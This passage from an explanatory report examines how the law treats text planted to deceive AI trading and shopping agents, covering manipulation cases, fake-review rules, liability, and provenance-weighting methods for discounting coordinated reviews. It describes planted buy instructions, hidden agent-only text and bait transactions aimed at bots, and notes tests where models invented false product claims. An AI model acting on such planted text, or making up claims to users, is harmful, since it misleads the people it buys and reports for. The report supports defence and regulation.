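
The dissenters argued that the traders had no legitimate reason for creating an artificial price, since their only aim was to profit from it. They also rejected the argument that the robot was to blame. They held the men responsible for repeatedly creating artificial prices, even though faulty programming made this possible. A human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the robot couldn't correct itself, so the two men could carry on for months. The dissenters thought the men should have reported the flaw to the regulator.

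The acquittal would do little to help the promoter, who lied under fifty names and so did not act openly. Norwegian law also separately banned trades combined with other deceptive conduct. The court found that this ban did not apply to the day traders, because their only misleading conduct was the trades themselves. But under the ban's regulations, courts were to consider whether a trader had spread false information before or after trading, as the promoter did. The court also applied a 2003 EU directive that the Market Abuse Regulation has since replaced, including in Norway.

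### Orders that a trader means to cancel

A US court was less forgiving in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used software that placed a small order he wanted to fill and large orders on the other side of the market that he meant to cancel. The large orders gave a false impression of supply or demand. Other traders, some using algorithms, reacted, and the price moved towards his small order. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

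A jury convicted Coscia of commodities fraud and *spoofing*, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. He argued on appeal that his orders were genuine because other traders could have accepted them. The appeals court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that the scheme was deceitful because he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, and Coscia later failed to win a new trial.

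Coscia's orders only implied a false message, while the promoter's false messages are explicit. *Coscia* therefore suggests that a US court would not excuse the promoter just because software read the messages. However, the decision did not directly address whether a program can be a victim of fraud.

### "Code is law"

Two recent crypto cases further supported the idea that "code is law", meaning that users may do anything a platform's software allows. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, a token issued by the crypto platform Mango Markets. The platform's software then let him borrow about $110 million against his inflated holdings. Prosecutors say he never intended to repay it.

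A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications). In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge also vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that prosecutors would have to decide whether to retry him on those counts.

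On the wire fraud charge, the judge found that Eisenberg had told the platform nothing false. The platform's software calculated the value of his collateral itself, and no terms of service required borrowers to repay. But Eisenberg was also accused of manipulating MNGO's price on other trading platforms. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court did not consider Mango's rules relevant to that conduct and looked at its effect on the wider market.

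Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their December 2025 brief, in which they argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They also compared Mango's algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans, and said that people controlled the algorithm and had paused it after Eisenberg's trades. If this argument succeeds, it will be hard to claim that lying to an AI agent isn't fraud, because an agent's owner can pause it too.

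The other case involved automated traders directly. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set a trap for bots that profit by trading just before and after other people's transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. They placed eight bait transactions, and the bots arranged their trades around them. The brothers also ran *validators*, computers that add blocks of transactions to the blockchain. Software called a *relay* passes blocks to validators. One of the brothers' validators sent the relay a summary of the next block with two important fields falsely set to zero. The relay didn't check the fields and revealed the block's contents. The brothers then substituted their own transactions, and the bots' owners lost about $25 million in 12 seconds.

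A jury deadlocked in November 2025. At a hearing in early 2026, prosecutors said that nearly every step was a trick aimed at particular bots, whose owners would have stopped the trades if they had known what was coming. The defence replied that the bait transactions carried no promise about the order of trades, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether Ethereum's penalty for the invalid signature worked like a rule, and the defence called it merely a "disincentive". Coin Center, a crypto think tank, had told the court that a conviction would impose an "alien code of conduct" on the people who run Ethereum.

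Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. She found no material misrepresentation and noted that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). The false fields were immaterial because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" (quoted in Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

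Chowdhary takes this to mean that a lie can't be material if nobody relies on it, which is probably too broad. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a wire fraud case don't have to prove reliance but must show that the lie could influence a decision. The relay ignored the two fields, so they could not influence what it did.

This reasoning weakens the promoter's position. False texts often changed the decisions of Wang and Saxena's trading agent, so such lies do affect the recipient's behaviour. The promoter also sold shares in a regulated market that bans false statements, whereas Clarke described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

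The two acquittals also differ in whether they can be appealed. Prosecutors could appeal Eisenberg's because a jury had convicted him, and an appeals court could restore that verdict without a new trial. The Peraire-Bueno jury deadlocked, and under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the constitutional ban on trying someone twice prevents prosecutors from appealing an acquittal that follows a hung jury. The Peraire-Bueno acquittal is therefore final, but as a trial judge's decision, it doesn't bind other courts.

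After the mistrial, the lawyer Elizabeth Roper said that the "code is law" argument seemed to have "resonated with judges and juries", but that such arguments depend heavily on the facts (Baker McKenzie, *Elizabeth Roper Quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek*, 2025). In both cases, the defendants mainly argued that they had made no false statements that mattered, which the promoter can't claim.

### Text that only a machine would act on

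A case would be harder to bring against a promoter who planted an instruction telling agents to buy the share. An instruction isn't true or false, and a reasonable investor would ignore it, so it's hard to call it a false statement of material fact. US prosecutors would probably have to argue that planting it was a scheme to defraud the agents' owners. EU regulators could try applying the ban on trades that use "any other form of deception or contrivance".

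The same difficulty could arise with a false claim that no sensible person would believe but that a weak model accepts. The promoter could argue that the law protects reasonable investors, and that a post's legality shouldn't depend on which models happen to read it. A regulator could reply that the promoter knew agents would read the post and worded it to deceive them. The regulator's argument seems stronger if agents make up a significant share of the market, but courts have not settled the point.

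### When the agent passes on the lie

One of the deceived agents might buy the share and then post praise for it, repeating the claim that customers have doubled their orders. The agent can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person, so a court would have to find a person or company responsible for the post.

In the US, an owner who knew nothing about the falsehood would usually lack scienter. The EU standard is stricter, because an owner may be liable if they ought to have known the information was false. Even if the praise was sincere, the owner could be liable because the agent promoted a share it already held. If the agent did not disclose the holding and later sold at a profit, the post would resemble the undisclosed-stake example in Article 12.

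An agent might learn to manipulate a market without anyone intending it, as Byrd's simulated trader may have done. US law fits this case badly because section 9(a)(2) requires a purpose of inducing others to trade. The EU rule on misleading trades may fit better. Norway's Supreme Court explained that the rules focus on effects because lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove, so manipulation can occur even if nobody intended it.

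Critics of an effects-based rule could object that it punishes owners for behaviour they neither chose nor foresaw. Its defenders could answer that owners profit from the agent and can switch it off, while the investors on the other side of its trades can do neither. A compromise would be to fine owners and confiscate their profits but reserve criminal penalties for intentional manipulation. EU law already allows this because it separates regulatory from criminal penalties.

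### The deployer who ignored warnings

Warnings make a company's innocent explanation harder to believe. If researchers tell a company that its agent is spreading false stock tips and the company leaves it running, a US court could find the company reckless. But recklessness is a high standard, and failing to fix every known weakness may be only negligence, especially if the company investigated the warning and added some protection.

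A company that knows a particular post is false faces much greater legal risk. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that someone who knowingly spreads another person's lie with intent to defraud can violate Rule 10b-5.

Prosecutors and plaintiffs may also struggle to use Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, a common route to holding those who control a lawbreaker liable for the violation. The lawbreaker must be a "person", so if the agent acted alone and no human had the required intent, there may be no violation for the company to be liable for.

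The company might instead have deployed an agent that was deceived. If the company knew that fake posts often misled the agent, customers could claim that it was negligent or had misled them about the agent's reliability. The company would probably point to its terms of service and to customers' decision to let the agent trade without approval. More specific warnings would strengthen this defence. Customers told only that AI can make mistakes would learn little about how easily a stranger's post could trigger a purchase.

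### The broker's duties

A broker rarely commits fraud just by carrying out a deceived agent's order, but it does have duties of supervision and control. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under this rule after faulty software sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market.

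The rule covers orders from agents as well as people, but it does not require brokers to check why a customer wants to buy. An agent misled by a fake testimonial can place an order of normal size at a normal price, which would pass every check.

US brokers must also supervise their staff and business under Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them. A customer's outside agent isn't a member of staff, so a broker can argue that the customer is responsible for it. This argument is weaker for agents the broker built or recommended. If such an agent suggests a share to a customer, the broker may also have to follow the SEC's rules on acting in the customer's best interest.

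In the EU and the UK, firms that execute trades must have systems for detecting and reporting suspected manipulation. A broker would have reason to investigate if hundreds of customers' agents bought the same obscure stock within minutes. The broker can see this pattern across accounts, whereas each customer sees only their own account. In the Norwegian case, the stock exchange's automatic alarms flagged the traders' activity.

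### Regulators and lawmakers on trading agents

Regulators have so far mostly relied on existing rules. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It also said an agent's many steps can make its decisions hard to trace. The FCA has said it will apply its current rules to AI and does not plan special ones.

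Wang and Saxena report that US lawmakers have started pressing the SEC to explain how it will supervise trading agents. Existing rules cover a person who lies to agents for profit. It is harder for the SEC to decide what a broker must do when all of its customers' agents may act on the same lie, because each order can be lawful and within the customer's limits while the orders together move the price.

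## Consumer law on fake reviews and purchases made by agents

Fake product reviews are illegal in the US, the UK and the EU, much like false posts about shares. Regulators usually don't have to prove that any shopper believed a fake review. The law is less clear about text that only machines read, and about who bears the loss when such text leads an agent to buy a bad product.

### The US rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a rule on fake reviews, 16 CFR Part 465, that took effect in October 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) contains the full text. Under section 465.2, a business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. The FTC does not have to prove that the business knew such a review was false, but if a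 business bought fake reviews of its own products, the FTC must show that the business knew or should have known they were false.

A "business" can be one person who sells a service, so the rule covers a freelancer who sells fake reviews but probably not a shopper who invents one for fun. A star rating counts as a review even without text. Websites are not liable for fake reviews merely because they host reviews written by other people.

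Section 465.4 bans paying for reviews that express a particular opinion, even if the opinion is honest. This covers the Amazon sellers who gave Facebook group members refunds for five-star reviews. It also covers a diving centre that pays for false hazard reports about its rivals. The ban on buying fake reviews would not apply to those reports because it covers only reviews of the buyer's own business.

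Section 465.6 bars a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent, which rules out many fake "best vacuum cleaners" pages. Section 465.8 bans buying and selling fake followers, likes and similar signals of influence. It might not cover bot upvotes on a review, since those make the review, rather than the seller, look popular.

Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, twenty fakes could cost a seller more than $1 million. But under the FTC Act, a civil penalty requires proof that the business knew, or should have realised from the circumstances, that the rule banned its conduct.

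### The UK and EU bans

The UK ban on fake reviews is in Schedule 20 to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* and has applied since April 2025. A review is fake if it claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. The ban covers submitting and commissioning fake reviews, and hiding that a reviewer was paid. It also covers people who recruit fake reviewers for sellers, according to Business Companion, a government-backed guide for traders.

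Anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The law firm Reed Smith notes that this duty extends to search engines. It may extend to shopping agents too, because the Act covers information "derived from, or influenced by" reviews. A star average fits that description, and so might an agent's statement that owners praise a toy's durability. If so, the agent's provider would also have to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, though this reading seems untested.

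*Directive (EU) 2019/2161* added two entries on reviews to the EU's list of practices that are always unfair. Entry 23b bans claiming that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. Entry 23c bans promoting products by submitting or commissioning false reviews or endorsements, or by misrepresenting genuine ones.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Liable if a business | Liable if acting commercially | Liable if a trader or acting for one |
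| Seller that buys fakes | Liable if it knew or should have known | Liable | Liable |
| Broker | Liable for selling fakes | Liable for offering the service | Liable for submitting or commissioning fakes |
| Platform | Not liable for merely hosting | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must take reasonable steps to check reviewers if it calls them real customers |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global turnover | Set nationally; at least 4% of turnover in the affected countries in coordinated cross-border cases |

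### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. By then it had alleged a breach of its rule on fake reviews in only one case, against the business-coaching company Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). A letter makes a later penalty easier to win because the recipient can hardly deny knowing the rule.

That month the FTC also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that subscribers could use to generate fake reviews. Mondaq reports that the agency decided the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and the order unduly burdened AI innovation. People who post the generated reviews are still liable, but the makers of general writing tools now face less legal risk.

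The FTC brought larger cases in 2026. In May the government sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly created thousands of listings for home-repair companies that didn't exist. According to the FTC, the company filled the listings with search keywords and posted invented five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star reviews. The supplement seller TruHeight accepted a $4 million judgment over its health claims and reviews, some of which were written by its own employees. The FTC will suspend the rest of the judgment once TruHeight has paid $750,000, because the company can't afford more.

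In November the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, without admitting liability, to settle FTC allegations about fake reviews, late deliveries and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Because the settlement covered all three, the amount is a poor guide to the penalty for fake reviews alone.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine companies without going to court. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026) counts 20 investigations since the new powers began in April 2025, and more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. These totals cover all of consumer law, so they are weak evidence of how strictly the CMA enforces the ban on fake reviews. In *How to make online reviews more reliable* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC called for better enforcement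 of existing law in the EU.

### Text that no shopper sees

Some of the text that misleads agents falls outside these bans. A seller's false claim to have 10,000 customers isn't a review, and neither is an instruction telling agents to buy a toy. General rules on unfair trading apply instead. Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a misleading claim normally has to meet two conditions:

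1. It is false or likely to deceive the average consumer.
2. It is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken.

Under the legal test, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. UK law uses a similar test, and the FTC considers whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to their choice. Regulators can skip this test for practices on the banned lists, because those are unfair in all circumstances.

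| Planted text | Fake-review bans | General rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fake review that people can see | Apply | Apply if it would mislead a typical shopper |
| Fake review that only agents can see | Probably apply | Uncertain |
| Seller's false best-seller claim | Mostly don't apply | Apply if it would mislead a typical shopper |
| Instruction to the agent | Don't apply | Uncertain |

The outright bans cover hidden fake reviews fairly well, since a reviewer who doesn't exist is fictional whoever reads the review. The US rule may be weaker on hidden forum posts. It defines a "consumer review" as one published on a site that is at least partly for collecting reviews, so a forum post might count only as a "testimonial", a promotional message that *consumers* are likely to take for a customer's opinion. A seller could argue that a hidden post doesn't meet that definition because consumers never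 see it.

Under the general rules, much depends on whether a person approved the purchase. If the agent repeats the hidden claim to the user, who then approves buying the toy, a consumer has received the false claim and it probably affected their decision. If the agent buys the toy without asking, the user decided only to delegate the shopping.

Courts could keep the human standard anyway. Sellers would then have a rule that doesn't change with every model update, but they could deceive agents with text that would never fool a person. Courts could instead consider how an average agent would react, but agents differ too much for this to work well. In Manic's shopping test, for example, Claude Opus never bought the fake deal that fooled other models.

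The best standard is probably the average consumer who shops through an agent. The EU directive already allows something close to this, because courts can consider the average member of a group that a practice targets. A regulator could run popular agents on the same page with and without the planted text and check whether their purchases changed. This would be stronger evidence than regulators usually have about human shoppers, who can't forget what they read and make the same decision again.

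US law offers another way to act against planted instructions. The FTC can ban a practice as *unfair*, even if it deceives nobody, when it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial harm. Users can't reasonably avoid an instruction that is hidden from them, and it's hard to see how one would benefit shoppers.

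### When the agent buys a bad toy

If an agent buys a $30 dog toy with fake reviews and the toy breaks on the first day, the user usually can't escape the contract by blaming the agent. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so courts are likely to treat it as the user's tool. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's software, but it doesn't clearly cover a bad choice by their own agent.

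The seller is the obvious party to compensate the user. If the seller wrote the reviews, the user could try to cancel the contract for misrepresentation, and the agent's log might show that the reviews led to the purchase. The Council of the EU notes that EU law also gives consumers individual remedies against unfair practices. Even an honest seller is normally responsible if the toy is faulty. But a seller who posts fake reviews may be hard to find.

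Online shoppers in the UK and the EU can usually return goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't need to prove that the reviews were fake. The US has no such general right, so buyers often depend on the shop's own policy. The right to return goods matters most when the product works but the agent paid too much for it, as with the more expensive T-shirt in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Returning it is then the user's best remedy, if they notice in time.

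Payment companies cover some losses. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but a purchase counts as authorised if the agent acted within the authority the user gave it. A US cardholder can sometimes raise a complaint about the goods against the card company, but generally only for purchases above $50 made near home. In the UK, credit card companies share liability for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The $30 toy is too cheap to qualify under either the US complaint rule or the UK rule. The user could still request a chargeback under the card network's rules, most plausibly because the toy was faulty or not as described.

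US law broadly protects marketplaces from liability for what their users post. In the UK, marketplaces must take reasonable steps against fake reviews, but if a regulator fines one for failing to do so, the fine doesn't refund the buyer.

That leaves the agent's provider, whose terms usually limit its liability. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, capped it at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous year. In the UK, unfair terms don't bind consumers, and a provider can't exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so consumers can't use it to get a refund for a bad purchase.

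What counts as reasonable care is an open question. A test from the US case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares a precaution's cost, B, with the harm it prevents:

failing to act is negligent if B < P × L

Here P is the reduction in the chance of a loss, and L is the size of the loss. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a one-sentence scam warning cut deception by 24 percentage points and the completion of legitimate tasks by 3. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of purchases take place on scam sites, each scam costs the user $30, and each uncompleted task wastes $2 of the user's time. The warning then saves about 7 cents per task and costs about 6, so it is only just worthwhile. It would be clearly worthwhile for a $300 purchase, so a careful provider might take more precautions as prices rise. Even if the provider had been careless, a user might lose the case, because US courts often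 reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

### Official guidance and the duties of providers

On 9 March 2026, the CMA published a research report on consumer agents and separate guidance for businesses (HSF Kramer, *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers*, 2026). The report's concerns include costly mistakes, users relying too much on agents, and agents secretly favouring the companies behind them (*UK regulator warns AI agents may exploit consumers not protect them*, 2026).

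Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for its AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent (Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026). This covers a shop whose chatbot gives customers false information. It helps a user less when their shopping agent relied on someone else's false claim, because the agent broke no law by relying on it. The user would have a better case if the agent had added false claims of its own, as some models did in Luo and Chen's tests.

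When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law covers personal agents. It said providers must give clear information, use fair terms and protect customers' interests appropriately. On 16 November, the CMA and the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications had written to ministers about developing such agents responsibly. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* notes that the CMA has so far concentrated on research and guidance. The CMA has not said who must refund a customer whose agent was deceived into making a purchase.

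Legal scholars disagree about what online companies should owe their users. In 2016 Jack Balkin proposed that these companies owe the people whose data they hold duties of loyalty and care, as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such duties would conflict with companies' obligations to shareholders. Applied to shopping agents, a duty of loyalty would forbid an agent's provider from steering users towards sellers that pay it. But a loyal agent can still rely on a fake review, so users would also need the duty of care.

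A stricter option is to make providers refund purchases that result from fake reviews, even if the provider wasn't careless. Providers can test their agents, spread losses across millions of users and pursue dishonest sellers, which one buyer of a $30 toy can't realistically do. The main objections are that users would pay for the refunds through higher fees and might supervise their agents less. Proving that a fake review caused each purchase could also cost more than the toy. A provider could avoid most disputes over proof by refunding small purchases automatically and investigating only large or repeated claims.

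## Weighing sources by origin and independence

Refunds and fines come after a bad purchase, but an agent might avoid the purchase if it stopped counting thirty reviews by one person as thirty opinions. *Provenance* is the record of who produced a piece of content, where and when. *Provenance weighting* means giving a claim more or less weight according to its origin and its independence from other claims. The agent only has to limit how much a suspicious group of reviews can count. It doesn't have to decide whether any one review is fake, which people and models do badly.

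### Counting thirty fakes as one review

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record each claim's origin, including the account, the site, the date, any proof of purchase and any page the claim cites.
2. Group the claims that probably share an author.
3. Give each group a weight.
4. Combine the groups with a *prior*, which is what the agent would expect of such a product before reading any reviews.

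For star ratings, the last step is a weighted average:

score = (n × m + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (n + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here m is the prior rating, and n is the number of reviews it counts as. Each r is a group's average rating, and each w is that group's weight. For yes-or-no claims, the agent would instead use Bayes' rule and multiply the odds once per group, not once per review.

Suppose a dog toy has twenty genuine reviews that average 3.2 stars, and the seller adds thirty fakes with five stars each. The plain average is 4.28. The agent knows that dog toys typically get 3.5 stars and treats this prior as worth five reviews. If it recognises that the thirty fakes belong together and counts them as one review, the score is

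(5 × 3.5 + 20 × 3.2 + 1 × 5) / (5 + 20 + 1) = 3.33

The score would be 3.26 without the fake reviews, so the seller has gained very little. But if the seller makes the thirty reviews look independent, the score returns to 4.21. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from grouping the reviews rather than from the prior.

Imperfect grouping gives partial protection. If the agent groups 27 of the fakes but counts the other three as independent reviews, the score is 3.50. If the seller posts 60 fakes and the agent misses six, the score is 3.64. Differences of this size matter because Allouah and colleagues found that a lead of 0.1 stars could decide most of an agent's choices between identical products.

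A weight of one is right for a group that adds nothing after its first review. Members of a dog club who swap opinions are only partly dependent, so their reviews should count for more than one but fewer than the number of members. Shao and colleagues cite a 1985 formula for this case by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, which assumes that the sources' errors follow a normal distribution:

w = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

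When the correlation ρ between the errors in a group of reviews is 0.1, thirty reviews provide as much evidence as 7.7 independent ones. Adding more reviews can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

### Finding out who wrote what

Similar wording is the easiest evidence of shared authorship to collect, but language models have made it much less useful. Metales and colleagues tested a detector that compares short sequences of words in news articles. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 versions reworded by three language models.

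The researchers then compared the names, dates, figures and quotations in two reports, and treated the later report as a copy if it added few new ones. This test caught 91% of the articles that the model phi4 had reworded, and it wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 also invented extra details, the test caught 74%. It caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists at two outlets had drawn on the same source. Product reviews would probably be harder still, because a typical review contains few names or figures to compare.

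Review platforms look at what accounts do. Zendel and colleagues describe a 2013 study of Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour predicted which reviews Yelp had filtered out much better than their language did. That may partly reflect how Yelp's filter worked, since nobody knew for certain which reviews were fake. Later methods look for accounts that review the same products within a short period, or build a graph that links reviews through shared accounts and products.

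Overlap in the products two accounts review is suspicious because it is unlikely to happen by chance. If a shop has 10,000 products and two accounts each review five at random, the chance that they have three products in common is less than one in a billion. Real shoppers don't choose at random, and thousands of them may buy the same popular toys during the same sale. Some overlap is innocent, which is a good reason to give such reviews less weight rather than delete them.

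The shop has most of the evidence about which reviews come from the same source. An outside agent usually sees only a username, a date and perhaps a purchase badge, so it can't do much to group the reviews itself. Zendel and colleagues suggest that platforms could pass on what they know from account histories and networks of reviewers.

### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

*Truth discovery* methods work out which of several conflicting sources are right. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) added a way to detect copying. Two accurate sources will agree on many facts without copying, but there are many ways to be wrong, so if two sources make the same mistakes, one has probably copied the other.

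Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a source that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other.

| What the two sources share | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |

One shared mistake is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than one shared truth, and two shared mistakes would favour copying by about 1,600 to 1. But identifying mistakes requires the right answers, and finding those requires knowing which votes to discount. The method therefore takes a first vote, estimates which sources copied from which, gives copied votes less weight and votes again, repeating these steps until the answers settle. It also estimates how accurate each source is.

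*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of rumours that spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. Truth discovery suits this kind of problem, especially when the same websites or data feeds report on hundreds of companies.

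This method works less well for product reviews. An account with a single review has no record of mistakes to compare, and a dog toy has no single correct star rating. The nearest equivalent to a shared mistake is a false detail that several reviews share, such as praise for the squeaker in a toy that doesn't have one.

### Trust that spreads between accounts

Another approach starts from accounts that somebody already trusts. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed it for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. Each user rates the others they have downloaded from, and a rating counts for more if it comes from a user whom others trust. The full calculation repeats this step until the numbers stop changing:

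new t = (1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p

The list t holds every user's trust score, and the table C records how each user divides their trust among the other users. The list p contains a few users the network trusts from the start, and a is the share of trust that returns to them at each step. In simulations, the method greatly reduced the number of fake files.

For reviews, the method's main attraction is that a ring of fake accounts can't create trust by praising itself. If no honest account trusts the ring, its total score is zero, however many members it has. But even a little misplaced trust can give the ring a large share of the total. Suppose honest accounts mistakenly give 5% of their trust to the ring, the ring's members trust only each other, and a is 0.1. The ring then ends up with 31% of all the trust in the network, because it passes none of it back. Raising a to 0.2 cuts this to 17%,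 but makes the scores depend more on the accounts chosen at the start.

Trust also shows only that an account has behaved well so far. A seller could build a good reputation with honest reviews of cheap products, then use that reputation to promote a bad, expensive product.

### What purchases, signatures and filings prove

Some records establish an origin more directly, though each proves less than it may seem to.

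| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | The account bought the product from this shop | Whether the seller refunded the price, and whether the review is true |
| Long account history | The account has existed and been active for years | Whether the same person still controls it |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact text | Whether the text is true, and whether someone stole the key |
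| Company filing | Someone with the company's login sent the statement to the regulator | Whether the statement is accurate |

A digital signature lets software check that nobody has altered a text since the key's holder signed it. This would help an agent tell a real retailer's page from a copy, if it already knew which key belonged to the retailer. A signature shows where a text came from but not whether it is true, so a dishonest seller can still sign a false claim. Reviews signed with the same key clearly belong in one group, but different keys are little evidence of independent reviewers, because anyone can create as many keys as they like unless somebody checks who receives them.

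Company filings are useful for trading agents because lying in one carries serious legal risk. A US-listed company generally has to report a finance chief's resignation to the SEC within four business days. An agent that reads about a resignation on social media can look for the filing, but a missing filing is weak evidence against a story that is only an hour old. Filings can also be fake. In May 2015, someone used the SEC's filing system to announce a bogus takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon, and the share price briefly rose by about 20%.

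### Weights based on the type of source

Agents could also give each type of source a fixed weight. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. The search system multiplied each document's relevance score by a weight for its type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

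The weights cut the share of planted documents in the top five results only from 32% to 28%, even though every planted document carried a low-weight label. Of the ten test questions, the share fell on four, stayed the same on four and rose on two. When the researchers gave planted documents more respectable labels, they were harder to suppress. The test is tiny, but it suggests that a document's type is a crude substitute for knowing who wrote it.

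When sources conflict, language models already tend to favor governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). That order is sensible, but Metales and colleagues note that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among sources also change with the task.

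Models are also easily swayed by statistics. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models compared several sources, one of which supported its claim with impossible statistics. They chose that source as the most credible 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when it gave only a minimal claim. The same models criticised the statistics when instructed to review that source alone, but they were also very critical of valid claims, so their criticism did not reliably separate good statistics from bad ones.

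Telling a model how far to trust a source may not work either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models that a predictor was right 0% of the time and then gave them its answer to a multiple-choice question. The models became more likely to choose that answer, when they should have become less likely to.

### Doing the grouping before the model reads

These results support weighting sources in ordinary software before the text reaches the model. Metales and colleagues tested a simple version of this by inserting true and false claims into real news articles and running both of their detectors to group likely copies. They then showed phi4 either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each group.

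| Claims that phi4 accepted | Every report shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% |
| False, reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| False, from two sources that coordinated without copying | 62% | 61% |
| True | 51% | 49% |

The first row overstates the method's benefit because the researchers had used one of the detectors to find the copied articles. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem, and the improvement there is large. The small Llama 3.2 model also became more resistant, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

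Counting groups without judging the claim itself worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim backed by two apparently independent groups let in 45% of the reworded claims with invented details and 99% of the coordinated ones.

Grouping reports by source can also discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly. When the reports were independent, their probabilities were typically off by 21 percentage points, but had been almost exactly right without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent reports, but it did better with fully dependent ones, which it had been counting several times.

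The researchers calculate that, for independent reports, taking the majority view of each source's reports would produce less than half the average squared error of keeping only the earliest. Keeping the earliest also gives an advantage to whoever posts first.

### Telling the agent to look for independent support

Adding an instruction takes much less work than building new software. Zendel and colleagues told agents not to reject a company on safety grounds without *corroboration*, which is support for a claim from sources that do not share its origin. The agents had to treat a hazard report as unverified if only a small minority of sources made the claim, or if the accounts making it resembled each other in wording, timing or structure. The agents could still mention the report to the user.

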